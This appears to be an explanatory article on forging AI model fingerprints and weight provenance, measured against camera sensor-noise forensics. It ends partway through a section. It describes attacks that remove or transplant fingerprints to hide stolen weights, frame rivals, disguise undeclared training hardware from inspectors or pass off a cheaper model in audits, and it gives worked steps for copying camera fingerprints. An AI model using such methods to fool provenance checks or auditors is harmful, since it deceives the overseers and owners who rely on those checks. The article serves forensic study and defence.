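# Forging model fingerprints and weight provenance, judged by the record of camera sensor forensics

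## What a fingerprint is and what it means to forge one

A model fingerprint is a measurable trace in an AI model's weights or outputs that people use to work out which model it is, where it came from or how its makers built it. The closest precedent is in photography. Small flaws in a camera's sensor leave a pattern in its pictures, and since 2005 researchers have used that pattern to link pictures to cameras. Developers want model fingerprints as evidence of theft or of a broken licence. Customers want to check that a seller is running the model it advertises, and governments may want evidence of who trained a model and on what machines. A fingerprint is little use for these purposes if an interested party can copy it from one model to another.

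A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation runs on the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on developers of the largest models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Whoever holds the file of weights holds the model, and can copy it, run it or train it further (fine-tune it). Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the last step of the computation as

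$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, $W$ and $b$ are weights, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The logarithms of these probabilities are the log-probabilities: a token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69. Most users see only the text. Some services also return log-probabilities, which give away much more. As Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, tells his students, researchers have recovered the whole final layer of a model from its token scores.

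Provenance is a model's true history: what it derives from, who trained it, on what data and on what hardware. A file of weights does not make that history plain. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The head of the French company Mistral then confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by a business partner's employee. Later that year the team behind another model, Llama3-V, withdrew it after admitting that it derived without credit from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsiders had made the case for this derivation by querying Llama3-V and studying its answers, so fingerprinting has already helped to settle at least one real dispute.

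### Trace, score and threshold

A fingerprint test needs a trace to measure, a score for how well two traces agree, and a threshold above which the tester declares a match. Its false match rate is how often unrelated items pass the threshold when nobody is cheating.

Camera identification is the best-measured example. Fridrich describes the method in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*. The analyst subtracts a denoised copy of a picture from the original and compares the leftover noise with the camera's known pattern, its photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). The score, peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), is the squared correlation at the best alignment of the two patterns, divided by the average squared correlation at alignments away from it. At a PCE threshold of 60, a test on 1,024,050 pictures from 6,896 cameras missed 2.4% of true matches and wrongly linked a picture to a camera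 2.4 times in 100,000.

Forensic scientists measure the strength of a match with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a reported match if the two items share an origin divided by the chance of a reported match if they do not. For the camera test, the ratio is 0.976 / 0.000024, or about 40,000. The ratio depends heavily on the threshold for reporting a match. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a statistical model to data on examiners of human fingerprints and found a ratio of about 500 at the threshold the examiners used. Lowering that threshold by one standard deviation would cut the ratio to 38.7.

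Tests on AI models have the same parts, though the scores separate less cleanly. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and recorded the 20 tokens that a layer near the end of each model ranked highest. Their score is the number of tokens that two models' lists share, divided by the number of different tokens in the two lists combined, averaged over the prompts. Models with no documented relationship scored 0.22 on average, and fine-tuned models scored 0.39 against the models they came from. But models trained independently on identical data, with no shared weights, scored 0.48. Each of the last two figures rests on three pairs, and correcting for shared vocabulary nearly closes the gap between them (0.33 against 0.35), so the order may not mean much. Models from two honest developers who trained on the same public text could still look as closely related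 as a model and its fine-tuned version, which fits Finlayson's point that "similarity is not provenance". Wu and colleagues therefore offer their averages as reference ranges and set no threshold for judging a single pair.

### Accidental traces, deliberate marks and outside records

Sensor noise is an accident of manufacture, and models have accidental traits too. Before training starts, a developer fills the weights with random numbers. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), these numbers already make the model favour some tokens over others, and the preference stays detectable through all later training. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell apart the text of models that differed only in their starting values or in the order of their training data. They took their results, from training on up to a trillion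 tokens, as a sign that models trained long enough on the same data come to behave alike, so such traces may fade from the outputs.

Developers also add marks on purpose. To watermark text, a developer can nudge the model towards a secretly chosen part of its vocabulary at each step. Anyone with the key can then count how many of the favoured tokens a text contains. A developer can also train the model to give a fixed, improbable answer to a secret question, then ask that question of any model it suspects is a copy. Specialists disagree on what to call these marks. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "fingerprint" for accidental traces and calls every deliberate mark a watermark. Xu and colleagues also use "fingerprint" for planted marks that identify the model itself, which they call "invasive" to distinguish them from accidental, "intrinsic"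 ones.

For forgery, whether there is a secret matters more than the label. To forge a deliberate mark, a forger must learn, guess or work around its key. An accidental trace has no key, so a forger with the same pictures or file of weights as an examiner can measure whatever the examiner can.

A signed record kept beside the model, by contrast, does not depend on any trace. It usually contains a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely. By publishing the hash on a known date, a developer commits to that exact file without revealing it. In a mock law-making exercise, Finlayson suggests public hashes for every deployed version, along with weight escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps a copy of the weights. As long as the hash function remains secure, nobody can forge such a record by adjusting a model. But the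 hash of a fine-tuned copy bears no resemblance to the hash of the original, so it cannot expose a derivative. It also does not prove the developer's account of how the file was made.

### What the attacker wants

In a fingerprint removal attack, someone who has taken a model alters it or filters its answers until the owner's test no longer finds a match. The filtering can be crude. In September 2024 a developer announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. Within days, Finlayson recounts, a user alleged that its online version merely passed questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleted the word "claude" from the replies.

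In a false claim attack, a dishonest accuser crafts evidence that matches a suspect model without altering the model. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that common ownership tests allow this. *FIT-Print* (2025) points out that timestamping the evidence stops an accuser from inventing a fingerprint after the suspect model is released, but not from registering one in advance that is loose enough to match models other people release later.

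A transplant makes one model, or its outputs, carry the fingerprint of another. Suppose a company is running a stolen model. If it only removes the owner's fingerprint, it has a capable model of unknown origin, which gives people reason to ask where the model came from. If it instead adjusts the model to match a freely licensed one, an investigator finds an innocent explanation and may stop looking.

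A forger can also transplant a fingerprint to frame someone. A developer could take a rival's openly released weights, train its own fingerprint into them, and circulate the doctored copy as proof that the rival had stolen its work. Camera researchers worried about framing first, since an attacker can estimate a victim's sensor pattern from pictures the victim has posted online and add it to an incriminating picture from another camera. Rules about how models are made create a third motive for forgery. A laboratory that had trained a model on undeclared chips might alter the weights to look like the product of approved hardware, or of a training run that an inspector had already passed.

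Forgers can also have an ordinary commercial motive. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a provider that charges for a strong model but serves a weak one fine-tuned to pass as the strong one. The provider has to fool the test, keep the weak model good enough for ordinary customers, and spend less on the disguise than it saves. Most transplants face similar limits, because a disguise is useless if it ruins the model.

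A fingerprint can resist removal and still be easy to forge. Liu and colleagues measure the two as separate errors. Removal succeeds when the test rejects a true claim of identity, and forgery succeeds when it accepts a false one. Sensor noise survives ordinary processing such as compression and filtering, but researchers realised from the start that somebody could copy it.

### What the attacker holds

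An attacker may have only a model's text outputs, its log-probabilities as well, or the full weights. These levels of access are called black-box, grey-box and white-box. Testers can have any of the three, but they often have less access than the person they are testing. For example, in the removal attacks of Nasery and colleagues, the thief has the weights, while the owner can only send questions to the thief's service.

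A transplant involves two models, and the attacker usually has more access to one than the other. The attacker fully controls the model that will carry the fingerprint, which is its own or a copy it holds, but may see only text from the model it wants to imitate. Access to log-probabilities narrows that gap considerably. Finlayson works on a signature that identifies a model from a single list of its token scores, and he names an open problem with it, which is that anyone who can obtain such scores can forge the signature.

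An attacker may also know the test, and one who designs the attack to defeat it is called adaptive. Zhang and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the scoring method and the kind of question the tester asks, but not the exact questions. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. An audit is credible only if outsiders can inspect it, so the auditor has to publish its method, and attackers can read it too.

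This knowledge saves the forger much work. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that small adjustments cannot make a weaker model reproduce a stronger one on every input. They also prove that the error can become very small when the tester's questions resemble one another. The forger therefore only needs an imitation that is accurate on the kinds of questions the tester asks.

### Why a low false match rate does not rule out forgery

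A test might never miss a true match and, when nobody is cheating, link unrelated items once in a million comparisons. A match would then seem to be a million times more likely if the items share an origin than if they don't. Thompson notes that an examiner might describe such a ratio as "extremely strong support".

Now let a share $f$ of the unrelated items be deliberate forgeries, and let a share $s$ of those forgeries pass. Writing $t$ for the rate of true matches and $m$ for the false match rate, the likelihood ratio becomes

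$$LR = \frac{t}{(1-f)\,m + f s}$$

If 1% of unrelated items are forged and 90% of the forgeries succeed, $fs$ is 0.009. Accidental false matches add only about a millionth to that, so the ratio falls from 1,000,000 to 1 / 0.009, or about 111. On the verbal scale that Thompson cites, a ratio of 100 is "moderate support". Reducing the rate of accidental false matches does not help, as the figures below show for forgeries that succeed 90% of the time.

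| Share of unrelated items that are forged | Ratio if the false match rate is one in a million | Ratio if it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 526,000 | about 1,110,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 11,000 | about 11,100 |
| 1 in 100 | about 111 | about 111 |

The camera test's measured false match rate is 24 times that of the imagined test. But under the same 1% of forgeries, its ratio drops from about 40,000 to 108, so the two tests end up with nearly the same ratio.

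The difference can reverse a verdict. Suppose an investigator searches a large collection of models and, before testing, puts the odds that any given model is a stolen copy at 1 to 1,000. A match that multiplies those odds by a million makes them 1,000 to 1 in favour of theft, but one that multiplies them by 111 makes them only about 1 to 9, so the model is probably not a stolen copy.

The 1% is an assumption, and the true share will vary with how much someone stands to gain from a match. It should be negligible in a study of holiday pictures and much larger where a match clears a suspect or ruins a competitor. The success rate $s$ depends on the test and its attackers. A million comparisons of genuine pictures cannot measure it, because none of those pictures is a forgery. Measuring it requires people who know how the test works to try to forge the fingerprint. Lowering $s$ is also the most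 direct fix. A second check that caught 99 in 100 of the forgeries that would otherwise succeed would bring the ratio back up from 111 to about 11,000, provided the forgers had not prepared for that check too.

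## Sensor noise identifies cameras, and the first copies appear (2006 to 2009)

Camera researchers first asked how often their test went wrong by accident. To find out, they needed a way to measure a sensor's pattern from ordinary pictures, which a forger also needs.

### Why every sensor leaves a pattern

A camera sensor is a grid of silicon pixels, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across, that turn light into electric charge. Manufacturing is never perfectly even. Some pixels come out slightly larger than others, and the silicon varies in how efficiently it converts light, so two pixels under the same light record slightly different brightness. A simple model of the picture is

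$$I = I_0 + I_0 K + \text{noise}$$

where $I_0$ is the picture a perfect sensor would record and $K$ holds one small number for each pixel, positive if the pixel responds too strongly and negative if it responds too weakly. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. $K$ is the PRNU, and it serves as the camera's fingerprint. Because it multiplies the light, its effect is strongest in bright areas and vanishes in a completely black picture. The noise term covers everything else, such as random variation in the light itself and errors in reading out the charge.

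The pattern is very faint. In Fridrich's example of an even grey picture, with a brightness of 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the average square of the PRNU term is about 0.5. A typical pixel is therefore off by 0.7 of a brightness step, or roughly half a percent. Sensors also have cruder defects, such as "hot" pixels that register light in the dark, and in 1999 Kurosawa showed that these could identify a video camera. That method needed some dark frames in the clip. The PRNU is present in any picture with light in it, and it stays the same over time and across temperatures.

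### Estimating the fingerprint

The analyst starts from a picture's noise residual, $W = I - F(I)$, where $F$ is the denoising filter. Most of the scene cancels out, but traces of edges and fine texture remain because filters tend to remove them along with the noise. In a single residual, the PRNU is much weaker than everything else.

Combining many pictures brings it out, since the scene and the random noise change from one picture to the next and the PRNU does not. Lukás, Fridrich and Goljan (2006), in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, took a plain average of the residuals. Chen, Fridrich and colleagues (2008), in *Determining image origin and integrity using sensor noise*, replaced the average with a maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the $K$ that makes the observed residuals most probable:

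$$\hat{K} = \frac{\sum_i W_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i^2}$$

The formula is a weighted average of estimates of $K$, one from each picture. Under the model, each residual is $W_i = I_i K$ plus noise, so dividing by the brightness gives the estimate $W_i / I_i = K + \text{noise}/I_i$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the error in this estimate has variance $\sigma^2 / I_i^2$, so brighter pixels give more accurate estimates. The best average weights each estimate by $I_i^2$, which gives the formula above.

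Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 and residual 1.6 in one picture, and brightness 50 and residual −0.5 in another. The separate estimates are 0.008 and −0.01, with a plain average of −0.001. The weighted estimate is (320 − 25) / 42,500, or about 0.007, because the darker picture gets little weight.

The variance of the final estimate is $\sigma^2 / \sum_i I_i^2$, so doubling the number of equally bright pictures halves it. For an analyst who has the camera, the best pictures are out-of-focus shots of a bright cloudy sky, without overexposure, because they are bright and have almost no texture. Fridrich reports that as few as 20 ordinary pictures can be enough for a good estimate, or about half as many pictures of sky. Video requires far more frames, often thousands, because cameras compress it heavily.

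### Removing what other cameras share

Averaging preserves anything that recurs in every picture, including patterns unrelated to the individual sensor. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The camera computes the other two from neighbouring pixels (demosaicking), which leaves a faint repeating pattern. JPEG compression leaves another because it works on small square blocks. Cameras of the same model share these artefacts, so their estimated fingerprints would correlate slightly even if their sensors had nothing in common. According to Fridrich, failing to remove the artefacts substantially raises the false match rate and lowers the PCE of true matches.

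To remove them, the analyst splits the estimate into four interleaved grids, one for each position in the repeating square of colour filters (one red, two green, one blue). Within each grid, the analyst subtracts each row's average from that row, then does the same for the columns. This removes repeating artefacts, which survive the averaging, but very little of the PRNU, which is random from pixel to pixel and averages out to almost nothing. A second filter, applied to the pattern's frequencies, suppresses artefacts that repeat less regularly. The removed artefacts can help to identify a camera's brand or model.

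### Scoring a match

To test a picture, the analyst takes its noise residual and correlates it with the fingerprint multiplied by the picture's own brightness:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(W, I\hat{K})$$

The multiplication reflects the model, in which the pattern is stronger where the picture is brighter. A raw correlation is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on the size and content of the picture. PCE corrects for this. Writing $s$ for an alignment, that is, a shift of one pattern against the other, and leaving out a small region $N$ around the peak of a picture with $m \times n$ pixels,

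$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{\rho(s_{\text{peak}})^2}{\frac{1}{mn - |N|}\sum_{s \notin N} \rho(s)^2}$$

Correlations at wrong alignments behave much like random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The PCE's denominator estimates that curve's variance, so the square root of the PCE is the peak's height in standard deviations. A PCE of 60 means a peak 7.7 standard deviations high. At any one alignment, a peak that high would occur by chance about 5 times in a quadrillion.

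An analyst usually tries more than one alignment. If somebody has cropped the picture, the fingerprint could fit at any of millions of positions. If somebody has also shrunk it, the analyst has to repeat the search at each possible scale, and Fridrich's search grid has about 200 steps between full size and half size. Every extra position is another chance for an accidental peak, so the analyst has to raise the threshold as the search grows.

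### How good was the evidence?

The earliest results covered very few cameras. *Digital Cameras Have Unique Fingerprints* (Schneier, 2006) relayed a report that Fridrich's laboratory had examined 2,700 pictures from nine cameras and linked every picture to the right camera. This is good evidence that the method can find a camera's noise pattern, but weak evidence that no two cameras share one, because nine cameras make only 36 pairs.

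Fridrich later put the method through a harder test with one Canon camera. She estimated its fingerprint from 30 pictures of blue sky, then took 720 ordinary photographs it had taken over four years. She cropped each at random by up to half in each dimension, shrank it to as little as half size and compressed it again. The method missed two, both highly textured. It also rejected all 915 downloaded pictures taken by more than 100 other cameras. But zero errors in 915 trials is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 300, which would be far too high for a criminal court.

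*Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) measured the method's rare errors on a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, taken by 6,896 cameras of 150 models. The test missed 2.4% of true matches and made 2.4 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. It did not have to search for cropping or scaling, so these rates apply to the easier version of the problem. It did include an average of 46 cameras per model, and cameras of the same model are the most likely to be confused because they share the most artefacts. The researchers hoped the study would help investigators use the method in court.

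The measured false match rate is about a thousand times what the bell-curve model predicts. The model puts the chance of an accidental PCE of 60 at around 2 in 100 million, even if an analyst searches every alignment of a four-megapixel picture. Some shared artefacts may have survived the filtering, and some of the "errors" may have been correct matches with wrong labels, since nobody supervised who uploaded what to Flickr. *Digital Camera Identification from Images* (Goljan, 2009) is devoted to estimating the probability of false acceptance. The measured rate is the safer one for an investigator to use.

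This false match rate is low enough to make a match strong evidence when police already suspect one particular camera. A match found by searching a large database is weaker evidence, because comparing one picture with the fingerprints of 100,000 cameras would produce between two and three false matches on average. Still, there was good evidence that fingerprints were unique for the cameras of that period, and serious doubts came only with later cameras that process their pictures more heavily.

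### The first doubts

All of these tests used pictures that nobody had tried to disguise. Schneier immediately asked whether someone could analyse 100 pictures from a camera and then doctor an existing picture to look as if it came from that camera. He guessed that this would be relatively easy. According to Fridrich, the original publication on the method had already shown that a correlation test cannot distinguish a genuine fingerprint from a fake one.

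Gloe, Kirchner and colleagues (2007) argued in *Can we Trust Digital Image Forensics?* that most work in the field had not seriously considered adaptive counterfeiters. They built two attacks to show this. One resized or rotated pictures without leaving the statistical traces that investigators look for, and the other made a picture appear to come from a different camera.

For the camera forgery they used flat-fielding, a standard correction in scientific imaging. The operator subtracts a frame taken in darkness and divides by a frame of an evenly lit surface, which cancels most of the sensor's pattern. Running the correction in reverse with frames from a second camera adds that camera's pattern. This requires calibration frames from both cameras, so the forger would normally need access to the victim's camera. The estimator of Chen and colleagues removes that need, because it works on any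 collection of the victim's pictures, including those posted online.

An older attack on watermarks had already worked the same way. A spread-spectrum watermark is a weak, noise-like pattern that a publisher spreads over a whole image and later detects by correlation. In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000) estimated such a watermark by filtering a marked image, adapted the estimate to a second image and inserted it there. They needed neither the secret key nor knowledge of how the watermark worked, and the attack was very effective against commercial and non-commercial schemes.

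Goljan, Fridrich and Chen pointed out in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010) that a sensor fingerprint is in effect a spread-spectrum watermark, so the same attack applies. It takes the forger a little more work, because the PRNU is too weak to copy from one picture and must be estimated by averaging many. The victim is worse off than a publisher, who can replace a leaked watermark, because a photographer can change the sensor's pattern only by buying another camera.

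### How the copy works

The forger collects pictures from the victim's camera, estimates its fingerprint $\hat{K}_E$ with the formula above, and chooses a picture $J$ from a different camera. Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint* provides the research group's own code in Matlab and Python, so the forger need not even write the estimator. There are two ways of planting the result:

$$J' = [J + \alpha \hat{K}_E] \quad \text{(additive)} \qquad\qquad J' = [J(1 + \alpha \hat{K}_E)] \quad \text{(multiplicative)}$$

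The square brackets mean rounding to whole brightness values from 0 to 255, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The multiplicative form imitates a real sensor, in which the pattern gets stronger with more light. If $\hat{K}_E$ is 0.007 at a pixel and $\alpha = 1$, the multiplicative form raises a brightness of 200 to 201.4, which rounds to 201, but a brightness of 20 rounds back to 20. An additive copy tuned to mid-grey, with $\alpha = 128$, adds 0.9 in both cases, so the dark pixel also goes up by one step, which a real sensor would not normally do. Goljan and colleagues still found that both forms can fool the test and that the doctored pictures looked identical to the originals.

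The algebra shows why. The forger's estimate is the true fingerprint plus some error, $\hat{K}_E = K + e$. After a multiplicative copy, the residual of the doctored picture is roughly

$$W_{J'} \approx \alpha J K + \alpha J e + \text{noise}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the first term equals what the victim's camera would have contributed had it taken the picture. When the analyst correlates this residual with a separate estimate of the victim's fingerprint, the first term produces the usual peak. The error $e$ is almost uncorrelated with that estimate, so it adds only a little noise. Using PCE instead of raw correlation does not help, because PCE divides the height of the peak by the background, and both are normal in the forged picture. Raising the threshold does not help either, because the forger can raise $\alpha$ to match, at least until the fingerprint becomes suspiciously strong.

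To detect pasted-in regions, Chen and colleagues had built a predictor of how strongly a block of a genuine picture should correlate with the fingerprint, given the block's brightness and texture. A forger could use such a predictor to choose a believable strength $\alpha$. Building it properly requires the true fingerprint, which the forger lacks, so Goljan and colleagues instead matched the score of another picture with similar content from the victim's camera.

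A forger can also be caught by JPEG settings that do not match the victim's camera, or by demosaicking traces that belong to another model. Using a second camera of the same model avoids most of these mismatches. Pixels at maximum brightness, such as those in an overexposed sky, carry no PRNU in a genuine picture, so a forger who applies the formula there leaves a pattern where none should be. The pattern of the camera that took the picture also survives, but Goljan and colleagues think a forger would do best to leave it alone. Removing it is difficult and can leave new traces, and an investigator without that camera or its other pictures has nothing to compare it with.

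The remaining term is the error, $\alpha J e$. The correlation test does not use it, but it contains remnants of the noise in every picture the forger used. The triangle test of 2010 exploits these remnants and the fact that the victim may still have those pictures.

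## The triangle test detects copied camera fingerprints (2010 to 2011)

Goljan and colleagues presented the triangle test at a conference in 2010 and in a longer journal article in 2011. In their scenario, Alice owns a camera and posts some of her pictures online. Eve wants to frame Alice, so she uses $N$ of those pictures to plant the camera's fingerprint in an incriminating picture from another camera. Alice has to show that this picture is a forgery.

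The researchers made the task hard for Alice by assuming that Eve had left no mismatched JPEG settings or demosaicking traces. They also assumed that no picture from Eve's camera had ever appeared in public and that Eve destroyed the camera afterwards, so Alice could not look for its pattern in the forgery. Alice still has her own camera and pictures, including the ones Eve used, although she does not know which those are. Eve has to use pictures that Alice took unless she can borrow Alice's camera, take her own pictures and delete them before returning it.

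### Why the forgery contains traces of the stolen pictures

Eve's estimator averages whole residuals, which contain the fingerprint along with each picture's random noise and remnants of its scene. Averaging over $N$ pictures shrinks each picture's noise to about $1/N$ of its original strength but does not remove it, so when Eve adds her estimate to the incriminating picture, she also adds a faint copy of the noise from every picture she used.

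A simplified example shows how large the effect is. Suppose all the pictures are evenly bright, the fingerprint $K$ has energy 1 (the sum of its squared values over all pixels), and the other noise $\Theta_i$ in each picture has energy 100. Then picture $i$ has the residual $W_i = K + \Theta_i$, and Eve's estimate is

$$\hat{K}_E = K + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Theta_j$$

To compare a residual with the estimate, multiply them pixel by pixel and add up the results (the inner product). Noise from different pictures is unrelated, so those terms roughly cancel, which leaves

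$$W_i \cdot \hat{K}_E \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Eve did not use picture } i \\ 1 + 100/N & \text{if she did} \end{cases}$$

For a picture that Eve used, the result is 6 if she averaged 20 pictures, 2 if she averaged 100 and 1.5 if she averaged 200. The result is always 1 for a picture she did not use.

Fridrich's formula for real pictures has the same structure. The correlation between the forgery and a stolen picture is multiplied by 1 plus a term proportional to the strength $\alpha$ of the planted fingerprint and to the energy of the stolen picture's private noise, and inversely proportional to the number $N$ of stolen pictures. If Eve plants a stronger fingerprint to be sure of passing the camera test, she also makes the leftover noise easier to find. Collecting more pictures makes her estimate more accurate and each picture's trace fainter.

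The traces can even be visible to the eye. Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González (2022), in *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates*, estimated the fingerprint of a Nikon D3200 from 25 pictures, mapped how much the estimate varied from place to place, and could recognise parts of four of the pictures in the map. In a deliberately extreme case, they combined one picture containing text with 24 dark ones, and the text survived in the estimate. They were worried about privacy, since police forces that exchange fingerprints estimated from seized pictures could reveal what the pictures show. Averaging more pictures reduces the leak slowly. By their calculation, doubling the number of pictures cuts their lower bound on the leaked information by at most half a bit per pixel. Estimates from uniform scenes such as a cloudy sky leak very little, but Eve would usually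 need the camera to take such pictures.

### Three correlations and a prediction

Alice can't identify the pictures Eve used just by looking for unusually high correlation with the forgery, because some pictures carry the fingerprint more strongly than others. In the units of the example, a dark or heavily textured picture that Eve never used might score only 0.5 against the forgery, while a bright, smooth one might score 3. A score of 2 would then be suspicious for the dark picture but normal for the bright one. Alice therefore needs to know what each picture would score if Eve had not used it.

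She starts by making her own estimate of the fingerprint, $\hat{K}_A$, from pictures that Eve cannot have had, such as new photographs of the sky. Then she takes a candidate picture $I$ and the forgery $J'$ and computes the correlations along the three sides of a triangle, whose corners are the candidate's residual $W_I$, the forgery's residual $W_{J'}$ and $\hat{K}_A$. The two sides that meet at $\hat{K}_A$ predict the third:

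$$\hat{c}_{I,J'} = \mathrm{corr}(W_I, \hat{K}_A)\;\mathrm{corr}(W_{J'}, \hat{K}_A)\;\frac{\mu(I,J')}{q^2}$$

The test multiplies correlations because, when two noisy signals share only one component, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with that component. In the example, a candidate's residual has total energy 101, so its correlation with the true fingerprint is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. If the forgery's own noise also has energy 100, the forgery's correlation with the fingerprint is about 0.1 too, and the predicted correlation between the two residuals is about 0.01. If the candidate was one of 20 pictures that Eve used, the actual correlation is about 0.058, about six times the prediction.

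The quality of Alice's estimate, $q$, is its correlation with the true fingerprint. A poor estimate lowers both measured correlations by the factor $q$, and dividing by $q^2$ corrects for this.

The remaining factor, $\mu$, deals with where in the frame the two pictures carry the fingerprint. Alice divides both into blocks and estimates how strongly the fingerprint shows in each. Writing $u_b$ and $v_b$ for these strengths in block $b$ of the two pictures, and $B$ for the number of blocks,

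$$\mu = B\,\frac{\sum_b u_b v_b}{\sum_b u_b \sum_b v_b}$$

With two blocks, $\mu$ is 1 if both pictures carry the fingerprint evenly, 2 if both carry it only in the left half, and 0 if one carries it only in the left half and the other only in the right. In the last case the two residuals share no part of the fingerprint, even though they come from the same camera.

The prediction rests on simplifying assumptions about the noise, so Alice checks it against pictures she knows Eve did not use. Plotted against their predicted correlations, the measured correlations of such pictures lie close to a straight line with slope $\lambda$ and intercept $c_0$. The slope is sometimes above 1, which Fridrich puts down to artefacts of the camera's processing that survived the filtering. Alice then asks of each candidate whether it lies too far above the line:

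$$c_{I,J'} - \lambda \hat{c}_{I,J'} - c_0 > t$$

Alice sets the threshold $t$ from the scatter of the unused pictures, so that only a chosen share of them, say 1 in 1,000, would exceed it by chance. The scatter is close to a bell curve, but extreme values are a little more common for some forgeries. The researchers used Student's t-distribution to allow for this. Alice cannot predict how far a stolen picture will lie above the line, because that depends on choices Eve made in private, so she can only control how often she accuses a picture wrongly.

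Fitting the line also means Alice does not need to know $q$, since a wrong value only changes the slope. Goljan and colleagues got nearly identical results whether Alice estimated her fingerprint from 15 pictures or from 100.

### Detection falls as Eve collects more pictures

For the main experiment, Alice's camera was a four-megapixel Canon PowerShot G2. The researchers made forgeries from six pictures, chosen at random from 250 Canon PowerShot A520 pictures they had downloaded from Flickr. Eve used the maximum-likelihood estimator. She lightly denoised each picture to weaken its own camera's pattern, then planted the fingerprint multiplicatively, at a strength matched to similar pictures from Alice's camera. A typical pixel changed by between 0.6 and 0.7 of a brightness step. To fit the line, Goljan and colleagues used 669 innocent pictures from Alice's camera, taken over about four years.

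The table gives the lowest and highest share of stolen pictures that the test identified across the six forgeries, next to the inner products from the simplified example.

| Pictures Eve used | Inner product for a used picture in the example (unused: 1) | Stolen pictures detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 | Stolen pictures detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100% | 95 to 100% |
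| 50 | 3 | 60 to 100% | 40 to 98% |
| 100 | 2 | 20 to 76% | 6 to 61% |

The same forgery gave the lowest detection rate in almost every column. More than a quarter of it was overexposed sky, where a real fingerprint disappears and the block-by-block estimate of fingerprint strength goes wrong. In a later version of the experiment, Fridrich also tried 200 pictures, and the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 fell to between 3 and 15%. She concludes that the test on single pictures breaks down at around 100 pictures.

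These rates are shares of the stolen pictures, but Alice does not have to find them all. Suppose her pool contains all 100 pictures used in the worst 100-picture forgery, plus 100 others. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, she would identify about 20 of the stolen pictures and on average only 0.1 of the others, which would be a very convincing defence. A low detection rate is a serious problem for her only when she has few of the stolen pictures, or so many other pictures that a handful of hits could be accidental. If she tests 1,000 candidates at this threshold, she should expect about one hit even if Eve stole none of them, so a single hit in a collection that large would not show that any were stolen.

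### Testing many pictures together

Alice can combine the evidence from all her candidates, including those just short of the threshold, instead of counting hits. Goljan and colleagues measured each candidate's distance from the line, calculated how probable that distance would be for an unused picture, and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities. An unusually low average means that the distances as a whole do not match those expected of unused pictures, but it does not show which pictures Eve used.

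They tried this on one of the forgeries made from 100 pictures. Alice had 200 candidate pictures, half of them stolen, and tested a random 40. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, testing each picture on its own detected 48% of the stolen ones, while the pooled test detected the forgery 99% of the time. At 0.0001, the figures were 11% and 82%.

In the simplified example, pooling helps because the total excess doesn't depend on how many pictures Eve uses. Each of the $N$ stolen pictures has an excess of $100/N$ over an unused one, so the total is always 100. Random variation in the total grows only as the square root of $N$. If Eve uses 1,000 pictures instead of 100, the evidence in each picture becomes ten times weaker, but the evidence in the whole set becomes only about three times weaker, provided Alice has the whole set and adds up the deviations.

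The original pooled test did not get the full benefit of this. When the scatter follows a bell curve, averaging the logarithms amounts to adding up squared distances from the line. Squaring makes small distances almost vanish, and it treats a picture below the line as equally suspicious as one above it, although Eve's method can only push pictures upwards. Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi (2018), in *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack*, kept the squares but gave those for pictures below the line a minus sign. Random deviations then largely cancel, while a small upward shift in every picture adds up.

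They compared the two versions with a Nikon D7000 as Alice's camera and a Nikon D90 as Eve's. In the hardest case, Eve used all 1,000 of Alice's public pictures, and the researchers cropped every picture to about one megapixel. The original version detected 8% of the forgeries, and the signed version detected 95%. With pictures of about two and a half megapixels, the signed version detected 99%.

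Barni and colleagues also measured how often the test called a genuine photograph from Alice's camera a forgery. This kind of false alarm matters more to a court than the kind counted in the 2010 experiment, where the test wrongly picked out an unused candidate. The researchers ran the test on 300 genuine photographs and set the threshold so that 3% of them failed. That rate is high for evidence, since roughly one guilty photographer in 33 would have a test result wrongly indicating that the photograph was forged. It is also far above the 0.001 of the original experiment, so the detection rates are not directly comparable.

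### Two forgeries and none of the stolen pictures

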